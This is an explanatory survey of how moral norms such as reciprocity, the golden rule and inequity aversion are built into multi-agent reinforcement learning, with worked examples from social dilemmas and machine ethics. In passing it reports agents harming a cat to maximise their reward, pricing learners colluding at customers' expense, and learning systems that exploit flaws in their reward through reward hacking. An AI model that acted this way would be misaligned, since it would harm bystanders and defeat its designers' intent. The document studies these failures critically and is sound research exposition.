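# Building Moral Norms such as Reciprocity and the Golden Rule into Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

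## What it means to give a learning agent a moral prior

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment. The designer usually writes the reward for a specific task, and an agent that pursues it will ignore whatever the reward leaves out, including what happens to others. One proposed remedy is a moral prior, a norm that the designer builds into the agent before or during training to bias what it learns about how to treat others. The usual candidates are reciprocity (treating others as they have treated you) and the golden rule (treating others as you would have them treat you).

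Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) give a small example of the problem in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*. A robot shares a grid with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns +1 for each time step it remains operative, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right beforehand harms the other. The episode ends if the cat harms the robot, but if the robot harms the cat, the cat leaves and the robot still earns its usual +1.

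The reward omits the harm to the cat. The reward for staying operative also creates an unintended incentive to harm it, because the cat is the only danger in the room and a robot that gets rid of it survives longer. Bussmann and colleagues found that the more weight a robot put on its own reward, the more often it harmed the cat. As a comparison, they tried a penalty of −100 per harmed cat, but adding penalties only covers the harms the designer thought of.

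### Learning from reward

At each time step the agent observes a state s, here the squares around the robot and what stands on them. It picks an action a, such as a move to the left, and receives a reward r and a new state s′. Its policy π is the rule by which it picks actions. What it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

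The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86, in an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in that state.

Under these values, the robot comes to prefer a room without a cat. Take γ = 0.99. Without a cat, the robot earns 1 per step indefinitely, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now suppose, for illustration, that the cat brings a 1% chance of ending the episode at every step. The robot's expected return is then V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, or about 50. Both figures ignore the 500-step limit. Running the cat over from the safe side therefore roughly doubles the robot's expected return, and no penalty offsets the gain.

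The agent does not know these values at the start. Q-learning is a way of estimating them: the agent keeps a table of Q(s, a) and after every step corrects one entry,

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and the learning rate η sets the size of the correction. The bracket holds the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the table predicted. If the robot's entry for bumping into the cat stands at 50, and the bump brings a reward of 1 and an empty room worth 100, the bracket comes to 1 + 99 − 50 = 50. With η = 0.1 the entry rises to 55. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry and now and then a random one, so that it goes on exploring. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network.

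Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. After an episode the agent makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed:

θ ← θ + β Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ

Here β is again a learning rate. Most versions replace Gₜ with the advantage, which is how much better things went than the agent expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the version used in many experiments in this field, also limits how far the policy can move in one update. The cat appears in all of these formulas only as part of the state, with no separate symbol for how it fares.

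### Several agents, each with its own reward

A Markov game extends this setup to N agents. Each agent i has its own observations, actions and reward rᵢ, and maximises its own return. The next state depends on the actions of all the agents. The simplest way to train them is independent learning, in which every agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents (its co-players) as part of the environment.

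What goes wrong is already visible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police question two prisoners separately. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by informing. With years in prison as negative rewards, and the agent's own reward first in each cell, *Reinforcement Learning* has these payoffs:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
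| Agent defects | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability p. The agent then earns −p − 5(1 − p) on average by cooperating and −3(1 − p) by defecting. Defecting is better by 2 − p, which is at least one year whatever the co-player does. This difference is also the slope a policy-gradient learner follows, so its probability of cooperating falls at every update. Both agents therefore learn to defect and get −3 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

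Repeating the game is not enough to make ordinary learners cooperate. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), two naive learners average −1.98 per round against each other on that paper's payoffs, while two agents built to reciprocate average −1.06. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes how Q-learners get stuck defecting. When the co-player mostly defects, occasionally trying cooperation only reinforces a Q-learner's estimate that defecting is best.

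There are exceptions. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Q-learners with no memory of past rounds can cycle between cooperation and defection, and spend much of their time cooperating, if joint cooperation pays well enough. Memory opens up more. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study learners that remember one round and never stop exploring. Such a pair has three possible equilibria:

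- always defect;
- grim trigger, which here means cooperating only if both cooperated last time;
- win-stay, lose-shift, which means cooperating if both made the same move last time.

Exploration keeps moving the pair from one strategy to another, so we should ask how long it stays in each. A strategy lasts when the Q-value of its preferred action is well above that of the alternative, because chance then seldom reverses their order. For some payoffs and learning settings, this favours cooperation, but the result is sensitive to the assumptions. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that agents learning against copies of themselves reach win-stay, lose-shift, but dropping any one of three assumptions is enough to prevent it.

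Economists care about cooperation between learning agents because of cases like pricing software, the example Meylahn and Schäfer have in mind. Two pricing programs that "cooperate" are keeping prices high at the customers' expense. Cooperation benefits the learners in a game, but it may not benefit anyone else.

### Social dilemmas in time and space

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard social dilemma: each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all do so. In a sequential social dilemma the agents play over many moves, and cooperation is a pattern of behaviour that no single action amounts to. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of such games, state the conditions. Everyone cooperating must pay better than everyone defecting, and better than cooperating alone among defectors. The game must also have the property of fear, of greed, or of both. Fear means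 that defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it pays more when many others do. (The Prisoner's Dilemma has both: −3 beats −5, and 0 beats −1.)

Four of these games recur throughout the research on moral priors.

Coins has two players, red and blue, on a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. *JaxMARL* (2023) notes that if both players ignore colour, their expected reward is 0. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), selfish agents learned to grab every coin, while prosocial agents took only coins of their own colour.

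In Clean Up, agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat, and the apples grow more slowly as waste fills a river some distance away. Cleaning the river earns nothing. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which every episode starts with slightly too much waste for any apple to grow, so an agent has to clean the river before any of them can eat.

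In Harvest, also called Commons Harvest, apples regrow faster the more apples there are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Selfish learners do well early in training and then worse, because they exhaust the supply sooner as they get better at collecting apples. Agents can also fine one another by firing a beam.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Escape Room, a game in which some agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that others can leave through a door and earn 10 each. In the five-agent version used in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), three agents must pull the lever for the other two to leave, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish learners earn 0 because pulling the lever benefits only other agents.

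*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) classes Clean Up as a public goods dilemma, in which an individual must make a sacrifice to provide something everyone shares, and Harvest as a commons dilemma, in which an individual is tempted to deplete a shared resource. In both, the selfish act is rewarded immediately and the damage comes later. Guo and colleagues mixed trained cooperators and defectors in varying proportions and found that defection is driven by fear in Coins and Harvest but by greed in Clean Up, where three agents have to clean before apples grow and any further agent does better by just eating. This difference probably matters for the choice of norm, because an agent that defects out of fear needs some assurance that the others will hold back too, while one that defects out of greed needs a reason not to live off them.

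The same experiments give an idea of how much is at stake. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents either on their individual rewards or on a common reward that all of them share:

| Game | Return with individual rewards | Return with a common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 164 |
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 |

Eccles and colleagues object to relying on a common reward instead of a norm, because it produces agents that a selfish newcomer can exploit by living off their contributions, and because agents in the real world often have no access to each other's rewards. Clean Up and Harvest are still in use. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) has open-ended versions of both games and uses language-model agents to check that they are still dilemmas. Some of these agents were instructed to care about the group, and others to care only about their own score.

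### Three senses of "prior"

"Prior" has a strict meaning in statistics and two looser ones in machine learning, and researchers who study moral agents switch among them rather freely.

Strictly, a prior is the probability distribution over hypotheses that an agent holds before it sees any data. The agent then updates this distribution by Bayes' rule. For example, an agent might start with a Beta(8, 2) distribution over the chance that a stranger returns a favour, as though it had already seen eight favours returned and two not. Its initial estimate of that chance is 8/10. After ten refusals, the distribution is Beta(8, 12) and the estimate falls to 8/20. With enough data, the prior has little effect on the estimate.

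An inductive bias is anything in an agent's architecture or objective that steers it towards some solutions over others. Eccles and colleagues class their reciprocity mechanism with the field's other inductive biases. A reward term that penalises inequality is another example, and if the designer fixes its weight, no amount of training changes that weight. The agent learns from experience how to satisfy the term, but not whether including it was a good idea.

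A default that experience can override falls between these. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that a robot that has learned that falls are dangerous to itself could presume they are dangerous to most other embodied agents, and could use this presumption as a prior when it first meets a new kind of agent. Mohamed and colleagues propose that an agent keep the model of its own reward "as a prior" and correct it based on what others do. Both are proposals for later work. In the algorithms they tested, the agent never revises the presumption.

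Those algorithms therefore work as inductive biases, whatever their designers eventually hope for. The advantage is that the agent keeps its norm even when data from a selfish environment contradict it. The drawback is that it also keeps the norm when the norm gives bad results. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, a robot may gain reward by plugging itself into a wall, but a cat does not. If the robot's fixed objective is to get for others what it values itself, it may try to plug in the cat, and no amount of training on that objective will correct the mistake.

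### Where a norm can enter

The most direct place to build in a moral prior is the reward. The agent then maximises rᵢ + Fᵢ, where rᵢ is the environment reward from the task and Fᵢ is an intrinsic reward that the agent computes for itself. If Fᵢ depends on how co-players fare, it is a social preference. The agent learns both its value estimates and its policy from this combined reward, so both reflect the norm and any error in Fᵢ.

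A designer can also change the agent's value estimate instead of its reward. Empathic DQN, the algorithm that Bussmann and his co-authors tested on the robot and the cat, averages the value the robot expects for itself with the value it would expect in the cat's place.

A moral prior can also enter a policy-gradient method at the policy update, where the return or the advantage weights each action. Mohamed and colleagues add to this weight a score for how well things went for the co-players, which leaves the reward as it was and changes only the direction of learning. The probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(a | s) over the policy's own actions is zero, and a term that is the same for every action cancels out of the expected update. Concern for a co-player therefore changes the expected update only where the agent's action affects that co-player's score.

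The norm can enter through the agent's model of other agents, for instance as the assumption that they gain and suffer from the same things it does. This model lets the agent estimate how another agent fares, which is empathy in the narrow sense, but the estimate affects the agent's behavior only if it feeds into the reward, the value or the update.

Finally, a designer can choose the agent's training partners. The best-known strategy for such partners is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. Eccles and colleagues trained one agent with a purely selfish reward in Clean Up alongside four partners that matched its conduct. The selfish agent learned to clean, because when it slacked the others soon did too. When the experimenters then let several copies of this agent continue learning together without the reciprocating partners, contributions and returns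 fell quickly. The agent's cooperation apparently depended largely on its partners, which is a reason to be careful about saying that such an agent "has" the norm.

### Scoring the group

Comparing moral priors requires a measure of how well the group did, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), the source of Harvest, used four: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. The main measures of how gains are divided are below, where Rᵢ is agent i's return.

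- Collective return is the sum of all the Rᵢ.
- Lowest return is the smallest Rᵢ.
- Equality, in the two-agent form of Bussmann and colleagues, is 2 min(R₁, R₂) / (R₁ + R₂). It is 1 when both get the same and 0 when one gets everything.
- Nash welfare, in the form that Mohamed and colleagues use for Clean Up and Harvest, is exp[(1/N) Σ log(1 + Rᵢ)] − 1. This is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each return so that a zero does not break the logarithm.

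Compare two groups of five agents:

| Returns | Collective return | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 500, 400, 0, 0 | 1,500 | 0 | about 40 |
| 270, 270, 270, 270, 270 | 1,350 | 270 | 270 |

For the unequal group, the logarithms are 6.40, 6.22, 5.99, 0 and 0. Their mean is 3.72, so the group's Nash welfare is exp(3.72) − 1, or about 40. Its collective return is 150 higher than the other group's, but its Nash welfare is about the same as that of five agents with 40 apples each.

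Mohamed and colleagues report a similar comparison in Clean Up. One set of agents, which had the others' true rewards added to their own, produced 1,530 apples. The poorest agent earned nothing, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and Nash welfare was only 70. Another set, averse to inequality, produced about 12% fewer apples but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost evenly, and its Nash welfare was 270. These figures use returns averaged over many episodes, which matters because agents that take turns cleaning would look unequal in any single episode.

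A plain geometric mean would give the unequal group zero. Nash welfare gives it 40 only because of the added 1, whose influence depends on the units. If apples are counted in hundreds, so that the returns are 6, 5, 4, 0 and 0, the same formula gives 1.91 against 2.7 for the equal group. That is 191 apples against 270, a much smaller gap between the same two groups. Scores from games with different reward scales are therefore not comparable, and even within one game it is safer to read Nash welfare alongside the lowest return.

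## The case for and against joining machine ethics and reinforcement learning

A designer's first decision is whether to build a norm into the agent at all. Researchers were debating this long before many of them used reinforcement learning, in a field called machine ethics, which studies how machines can behave ethically towards people and other machines. *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, a survey chapter, traces the name to 1987 and the field's growth to 2004 and 2005, when it got its own symposium. The chapter also lists four kinds of ethical agent that the philosopher James Moor distinguished:

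- ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not;
- implicit ethical agents, which have ethical considerations such as safety built into their design;
- explicit ethical agents, which process ethical information and resolve conflicts between principles;
- full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentions and free will.

Machine ethics aims to build explicit ethical agents, which weigh moral principles against one another. The robot that shares a room with a cat is an ethical impact agent. Adding a fixed moral term to its reward probably makes it an implicit ethical agent, since it still doesn't weigh principles.

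Some critics regard anything short of a full ethical agent as fakery. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) responds that a system built on a large language model can be like an actor who portrays virtue without having it, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. This seems right for a cat in a robot's path, because a collision hurts the cat just as much whatever goes on inside the robot. But an imitation may not be reliable in situations that nobody tested.

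### A robot that followed Asimov's first law

Early machine ethics relied mostly on logic, and little of it ran on hardware. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had put moral principles into real robots. One was their own earlier work, described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014).

The robot carries a simulator of itself and its surroundings, called a consequence engine. According to Robohub, the engine tests about 30 possible next actions every half second and blocks those with bad results. Under its ethical rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least unsafe for the human, even at some risk to itself. This rule is close to Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one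 come to harm.

In the experiment, a second robot played the human and drove towards a virtual hole. The ethical robot intercepted it every time. Winfield's team then added another stand-in for a human, also heading for the hole, and ran the test 33 times. The robot saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. In those 14 runs it had time to save one, but it started towards one, detected the other, turned, and arrived too late for either. Winfield had given it no rule for choosing, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write one.

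Bussmann and colleagues point out that this system closely resembles model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses a model of its environment to predict the results of its actions before it picks one. They take this as a sign that machine ethics was reinventing tools that machine learning already had. I think the failed rescues also support their view, because the robot's rule doesn't penalize changing course. A reinforcement learner trained on whole episodes would get a lower return whenever it wavered between rescues, and could learn to commit to one without anyone writing a rule about commitment.

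### Reasons to build a norm in

Bussmann and colleagues give three reasons for putting a norm into a learning agent. One, which the cat example illustrates, is that nobody can list every harm in advance. *Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty* (2021) makes the same point about robotic vacuum cleaners.

Their next reason is that agents in the real world will face ethical trade-offs whether or not the designer has planned for them. Hard-coding an acceptable response to each is probably impossible. People have to act without agreeing on ethics, and Bussmann and colleagues think machines may need to be equally pragmatic. This is a good argument that the agent will end up with some policy towards others, but it doesn't help the designer choose one.

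Finally, a norm can serve as a first guess about an unfamiliar agent. The alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, but a robot meeting a cat for the first time has not yet observed any cat behaviour. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) go further in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, arguing that moral decisions require empathy because an agent cannot judge a choice without understanding its effect on others.

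In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) had already argued for joining the two fields. They began with the limits of rule-based systems, which cannot reason about conditions that nobody encoded or act sensibly when unsure what is ethical. MedEthEx, a program that advised on medical decisions, could learn from examples which duties should override others, but its designers had to supply the duties.

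Abel and colleagues instead treat the correct ethical reward as a hidden fact about the world. Their agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, which means that it cannot see the full state and keeps a probability for each state it might be in. They illustrate this with Cake or Death, an absurd problem that is easy to calculate. The agent thinks it equally likely that baking a cake is ethical, which would be worth 1, or that killing three people is ethical, which would be worth 3. The wrong choice is worth 0, and asking a companion is free. The expected values are:

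- bake at once: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- kill at once: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- ask, then act on the answer: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

The agent asks, as one would want, but if it could not ask, the best policy would be to kill.

Their other example, Burning Room, has a robot fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot does not know whether its owner values the object or the robot more. If there is a fire, the short route may destroy the robot. The long route is slower, and asking the owner lowers the score by 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask first if there is a fire. Their figures support this only if the robot initially believes that the owner probably values the object more. If both preferences are equally likely, taking the long route without asking scores 5.7, while asking scores at most −0.5 + (5.7 + 6.5)/2 = 5.6. Whether the robot asks therefore depends on small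 differences between numbers the designer chose.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise the related complaint that in one state of Cake or Death, the reward function makes killing three people the morally right act. They credit the framework for having a separate ethical reward, since this gives a standard for calling behaviour moral or immoral, but the agent follows whatever standard it is given.

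### From written rules to learned values

Machine ethicists call an approach top-down if the designer states the moral principles and bottom-up if the system learns them from data or experience. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, treat these as the ends of a scale:

| Place on the scale | Example | What the designer fixes | What the system learns |
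|---|---|---|---|
| Fully top-down | Logical rules | The rules | Nothing about morality |
| Mostly top-down | Reinforcement learning with a supervisor that removes forbidden actions | Which actions to forbid | How to do the task with the rest |
| Middle | Reinforcement learning with a moral intrinsic reward | What counts as good | How to bring it about |
| Mostly bottom-up | Constitutional AI, in which a language model gives feedback based on written principles | The principles, in words | How to apply them |
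| Fully bottom-up | Inverse reinforcement learning; learning from human feedback | Whose behaviour or judgements to use | The values and the behaviour |

A regulator can read explicit rules and check whether the machine complies. However, a word like "harm" is hard to define for every environment, and conflicting rules can leave a machine unable to choose an action. Learning systems adapt, and they can pick up preferences that people hold but cannot state. But they need a great deal of experience, can learn to exploit flaws in their reward (reward hacking), and are vulnerable to attackers who tamper with the training data.

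Tennant and colleagues therefore favour hybrids, in which the designer states a principle explicitly and the agent learns how to follow it. They also cite the philosopher Peter Railton's argument that moral learning should be part of an agent's training from the start. A moral component added at the end may be easy to remove without harming the agent's other abilities, and some research suggests that safety training of language models has this weakness.

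The case for hybrids rests partly on the faults of the two approaches they combine, and hybrids keep some of those faults. Designers still have to define harm in a moral reward, and an agent can exploit a flaw in that reward as in any other. The advantage is that designers can check the learned behaviour against a stated principle. Most algorithms with a moral prior, including Empathic DQN, are hybrids of this kind.

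It is hard to judge from the research so far how well such methods work. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched for work published before 4 January 2024 and narrowed 605 hits to 62 relevant papers (another passage of the review gives 48). The number of relevant papers rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023. The review lists 22 papers that built in ethics by changing the reward function, eight that changed the policy and three that changed the value function.

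The review lists 13 papers that used the values of human experts, 12 based on duties or rules, 11 based on consequences and four based on virtue, with some overlap. Most of the papers did not state an ethical theory, and the reviewers classed a paper as consequentialist if it mentioned no explicit rules or norms. The consequentialist count therefore probably includes many papers by researchers who never chose that theory.

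The test environments vary so much that results are hard to compare. In one, Pac-Man must avoid eating ghosts. In another, an agent must put rubbish blocking its path in a bin instead of throwing it at others. Sharing resources among several agents was the only common type of problem, and only two papers used fairly sophisticated simulations, one of an electricity grid and one of a financial market. Researchers generally compared their ethical agent with an agent that had no ethics, so the results seldom show whether one norm works better than another. Some tasks, such as avoiding forbidden squares on a grid, were hard to distinguish from ordinary safety problems.

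Vishwanath and colleagues asked for common benchmarks and closer ties with moral philosophy. Progress on the second request seems slow. Two years later, Knoks and Slavkovik still find that researchers who use reinforcement learning for ethics typically overlook moral philosophy.

### Can a reward express a duty?

Winfield's robot judged actions by their results for a practical reason. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* explains that a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue. Reinforcement learning also tends to judge actions by their results. It assumes what *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) calls the reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. The same paper proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, meaning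 one that does not depend on earlier history.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a single reward cannot express some moral-sounding objectives. They consider an agent with several rewards, such as one for its task and one for avoiding harm. They prove that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as the overall objective only if that objective amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in trivial cases, this excludes objectives that give one reward strict priority over another, maximise the lowest of several returns, or require a minimum level of one before pursuing another.

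Raising the penalty for harming the cat lowers the risk that the agent will accept for a given gain, but it never gives the cat absolute priority. Suppose the penalty is 100, and one policy earns 20 points more than a harmless policy but has a 10% chance of harming the cat. The expected penalty is 10, so the agent chooses the risky policy. Raising the penalty to 1,000 rules that policy out, but a policy with the same gain and a 1% chance of harm still has a higher expected score than the harmless one.

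The designer can avoid this problem if only one particular policy needs to come out best. Skalse and Abate show that a suitable reward always exists when that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

Knoks and Slavkovik reach a similar view from philosophy. They argue that rewards come in degrees, as goodness and badness do, whereas an act is simply right or wrong. A single reward also can't represent separate moral reasons. Someone who saves a drowning child and so breaks a promise to meet a friend has done the right thing, but seems to owe the friend an apology because the promise still counts for something. If the two reasons are added into one number, that number can't explain why an apology seems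 due.

They prefer methods with several reward functions, one for each value. The example they discuss ranks the values in a fixed order and satisfies the highest first. This protects the higher-ranked values, but it also applies the same order in every situation, even though a promise may sometimes outweigh a person's welfare, depending on the stakes.

Another reply is to leave the duty out of the reward. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) describe a home-care robot that has to remind someone to take medication, help with a shower and make breakfast. A reward for speed is easy to write, but it is much harder to write one that also respects the expectation that breakfast usually follows the shower, that medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and that the person may linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas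 state such norms in a formal logic and search for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the formula.

Their algorithm provably reaches a local optimum, though not necessarily the best policy overall. It treats other agents as part of the environment's randomness, which is a serious limitation when those agents learn and respond. Someone also has to write the formula, so the difficulty of anticipating every case remains.

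Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, criticise both fixed rules, which they find brittle in unfamiliar situations, and single rewards, which hide trade-offs. They want agents with stable dispositions. One method they discuss pulls the policy towards a template of virtuous behaviour, which they call a virtue prior. The agent maximises

E[R] − λL

where E[R] is its expected reward, L is the mean squared difference between its action probabilities and the template's, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Take a single choice between an honest and a dishonest action, where honesty costs 1 point and the template is honest 90% of the time. The best probability of honesty is then 0.9 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.4 for λ = 1 and 0.8 for λ = 5. However large λ becomes, it never exceeds 0.9, so the agent also inherits the template's lapses. Ghasemi and Crowley themselves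 wonder whether such methods reduce ethics to a single number after all.

### Whose norm?

Even a norm that a designer can express exactly may be the wrong one, and people disagree about ethics. Vishwanath and colleagues worry that a developer's biases can affect thousands of people who do not share them, and that later researchers may inherit those biases by building on the same code. Most of the papers they reviewed did not specify who had decided what was right. Letting users choose the norms would take the decision away from the developer, but too many settings could make a system tiresome to use.

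Tennant and colleagues set aside the question of whose values to use, arguing that their methods work with whatever values the designer puts in. That is reasonable for a paper on methods, but a designer releasing a system has to answer the question. Leaving the norm out isn't neutral either, as the cat example shows, so the objection mainly concerns which norm to choose and how openly to state it.

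Moral disagreement is a weaker objection to norms with wide support. Bussmann and colleagues chose the golden rule partly because it appears in many ethical and religious traditions. But people who agree on a principle can still disagree about how to apply it, and Ghasemi and Crowley note that ideas such as justice and dignity vary between communities. They ask researchers to state the value choices behind their benchmarks and to draw on more traditions, including Daoism, whose idea of *wu-wei* they interpret as a preference for minimal and reversible interventions.

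They also want virtue priors that designers can update as norms change. Updating would address much of the worry about spreading one person's mistake, but their paper is a research agenda and does not test a way to do it. In the meantime, critics can at least find and correct an explicit norm.

### Learning values from people instead

A designer could avoid choosing a norm by having the agent learn from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, and the system learns a reward from their judgements and is then trained to maximise it. Developers have used this method to make language models less toxic without defining toxicity for every possible sentence. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) proposed an even simpler method, which assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever its goal,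 and steers the agent towards what people ordinarily do.

*Background knowledge and State of the Art* objects that an agent's distance from average human behaviour does not show what has gone wrong. An agent that satisfies every value but one may be as close to the average as an agent that satisfies all of them halfway, so a designer cannot tell from the distance which of the two has been trained.

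Human feedback has a related gap. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) grants that it probably reduces reward hacking, but nothing in the method ensures that the people giving feedback are making moral judgements rather than rating what they like. Tennant and colleagues are less optimistic about reward hacking, which they say feedback does not solve. They add that raters disagree with one another and differ across cultures. Choosing whom to recruit as raters therefore involves choosing whose ethics to use.

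Knoks and Slavkovik also mention that moral behaviour learned from feedback may not carry over to a new environment, and that an agent trained this way can justify a decision only by reporting that it maximised the reward. An agent with a hand-written moral reward has much the same trouble, although its designer can at least point to the principle behind the reward.

Feedback also takes people's time, and it arrives only after someone has seen the behaviour or thought to ask about it. Bussmann and colleagues therefore present their norm as a complement to learning from people. They suggest that other agents could signal when the norm has hurt them. Such a robot would avoid running into the first cat it met, and could learn from the cat's protests not to plug the cat into the wall.

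## Writing a norm as a reward and setting its weight

A norm usually starts as a sentence, but a learning agent needs a number at every step. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, give a template for getting from one to the other. In their example, two agents walk along a street where a piece of garbage may block the way. The rule "don't throw garbage at people" becomes:

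- a condition: the agent has garbage in front of it and another agent next to it;
- an action that the rule forbids or requires under that condition: here it forbids throwing the garbage at the other agent;
- a penalty p for breaking the rule.

Whenever the condition holds and the agent breaks the rule, it loses p. Rules of this kind only set a minimum, so the template also has a reward for acts that are good but not required, such as taking the garbage to a bin. At each step the agent receives

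R₀ + R_N + R_E

where R₀ is the environment reward, R_N collects the penalties and R_E the rewards for praiseworthy acts.

This suits rules about particular actions. Formulas for fairness need the co-player's payoffs as inputs, and formulas for reciprocity need its past moves.

### Five moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote five norms as rewards simple enough to work out by hand. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator it exploits gets 1. The moral agents do not learn from these payoffs directly. Each learns from a moral reward that takes their place:

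- Utilitarian: the sum of the two payoffs.
- Deontological: −5 for defecting against a co-player that cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- Equality: 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum.
- Kindness: 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.
- Mixed: half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating.

Four of these depend only on the current round, so we can tabulate them next to the selfish agent's reward:

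| Reward | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With these payoffs, a utilitarian agent does better by cooperating whatever its co-player does. It gets 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 4 against a defector. If an exploited cooperator got −1 instead of 1, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a utilitarian would do better to defect against a defector, because it would get 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

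An equality agent gets 1 whenever the two moves match. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection therefore earn it the same reward, and either can be stable. The formula also assumes positive payoffs. With the prison sentences used earlier, where a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −5, exploitation scores 1 − 5/(−5) = 2. Equal treatment scores only 1, so the formula would reward exploitation more.

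The deontological agent loses 5 if it defects against a co-player that has just cooperated. If the co-player has just defected, the agent gets 0 whichever move it makes, so it has no reason to retaliate. Its norm is therefore weaker than tit-for-tat, which answers defection with defection.

### What the agents learned

Tennant and colleagues trained every pairing of these five types and a selfish learner. Each agent used tabular Q-learning, with the pair of moves from the previous round as its state. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, choosing at random at first and exploring less over time, and the researchers repeated this 100 times.

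They also used two other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so greed is the only reason to defect. In the Stag Hunt, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will.

The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always ended up cooperating with one another in all three games. Against a selfish learner they fared much worse:

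| Game | Runs ending with the selfish learner exploiting them | Runs ending in mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 0% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 56–57% | over 40% |
| Stag Hunt | up to 43% | over 55% |

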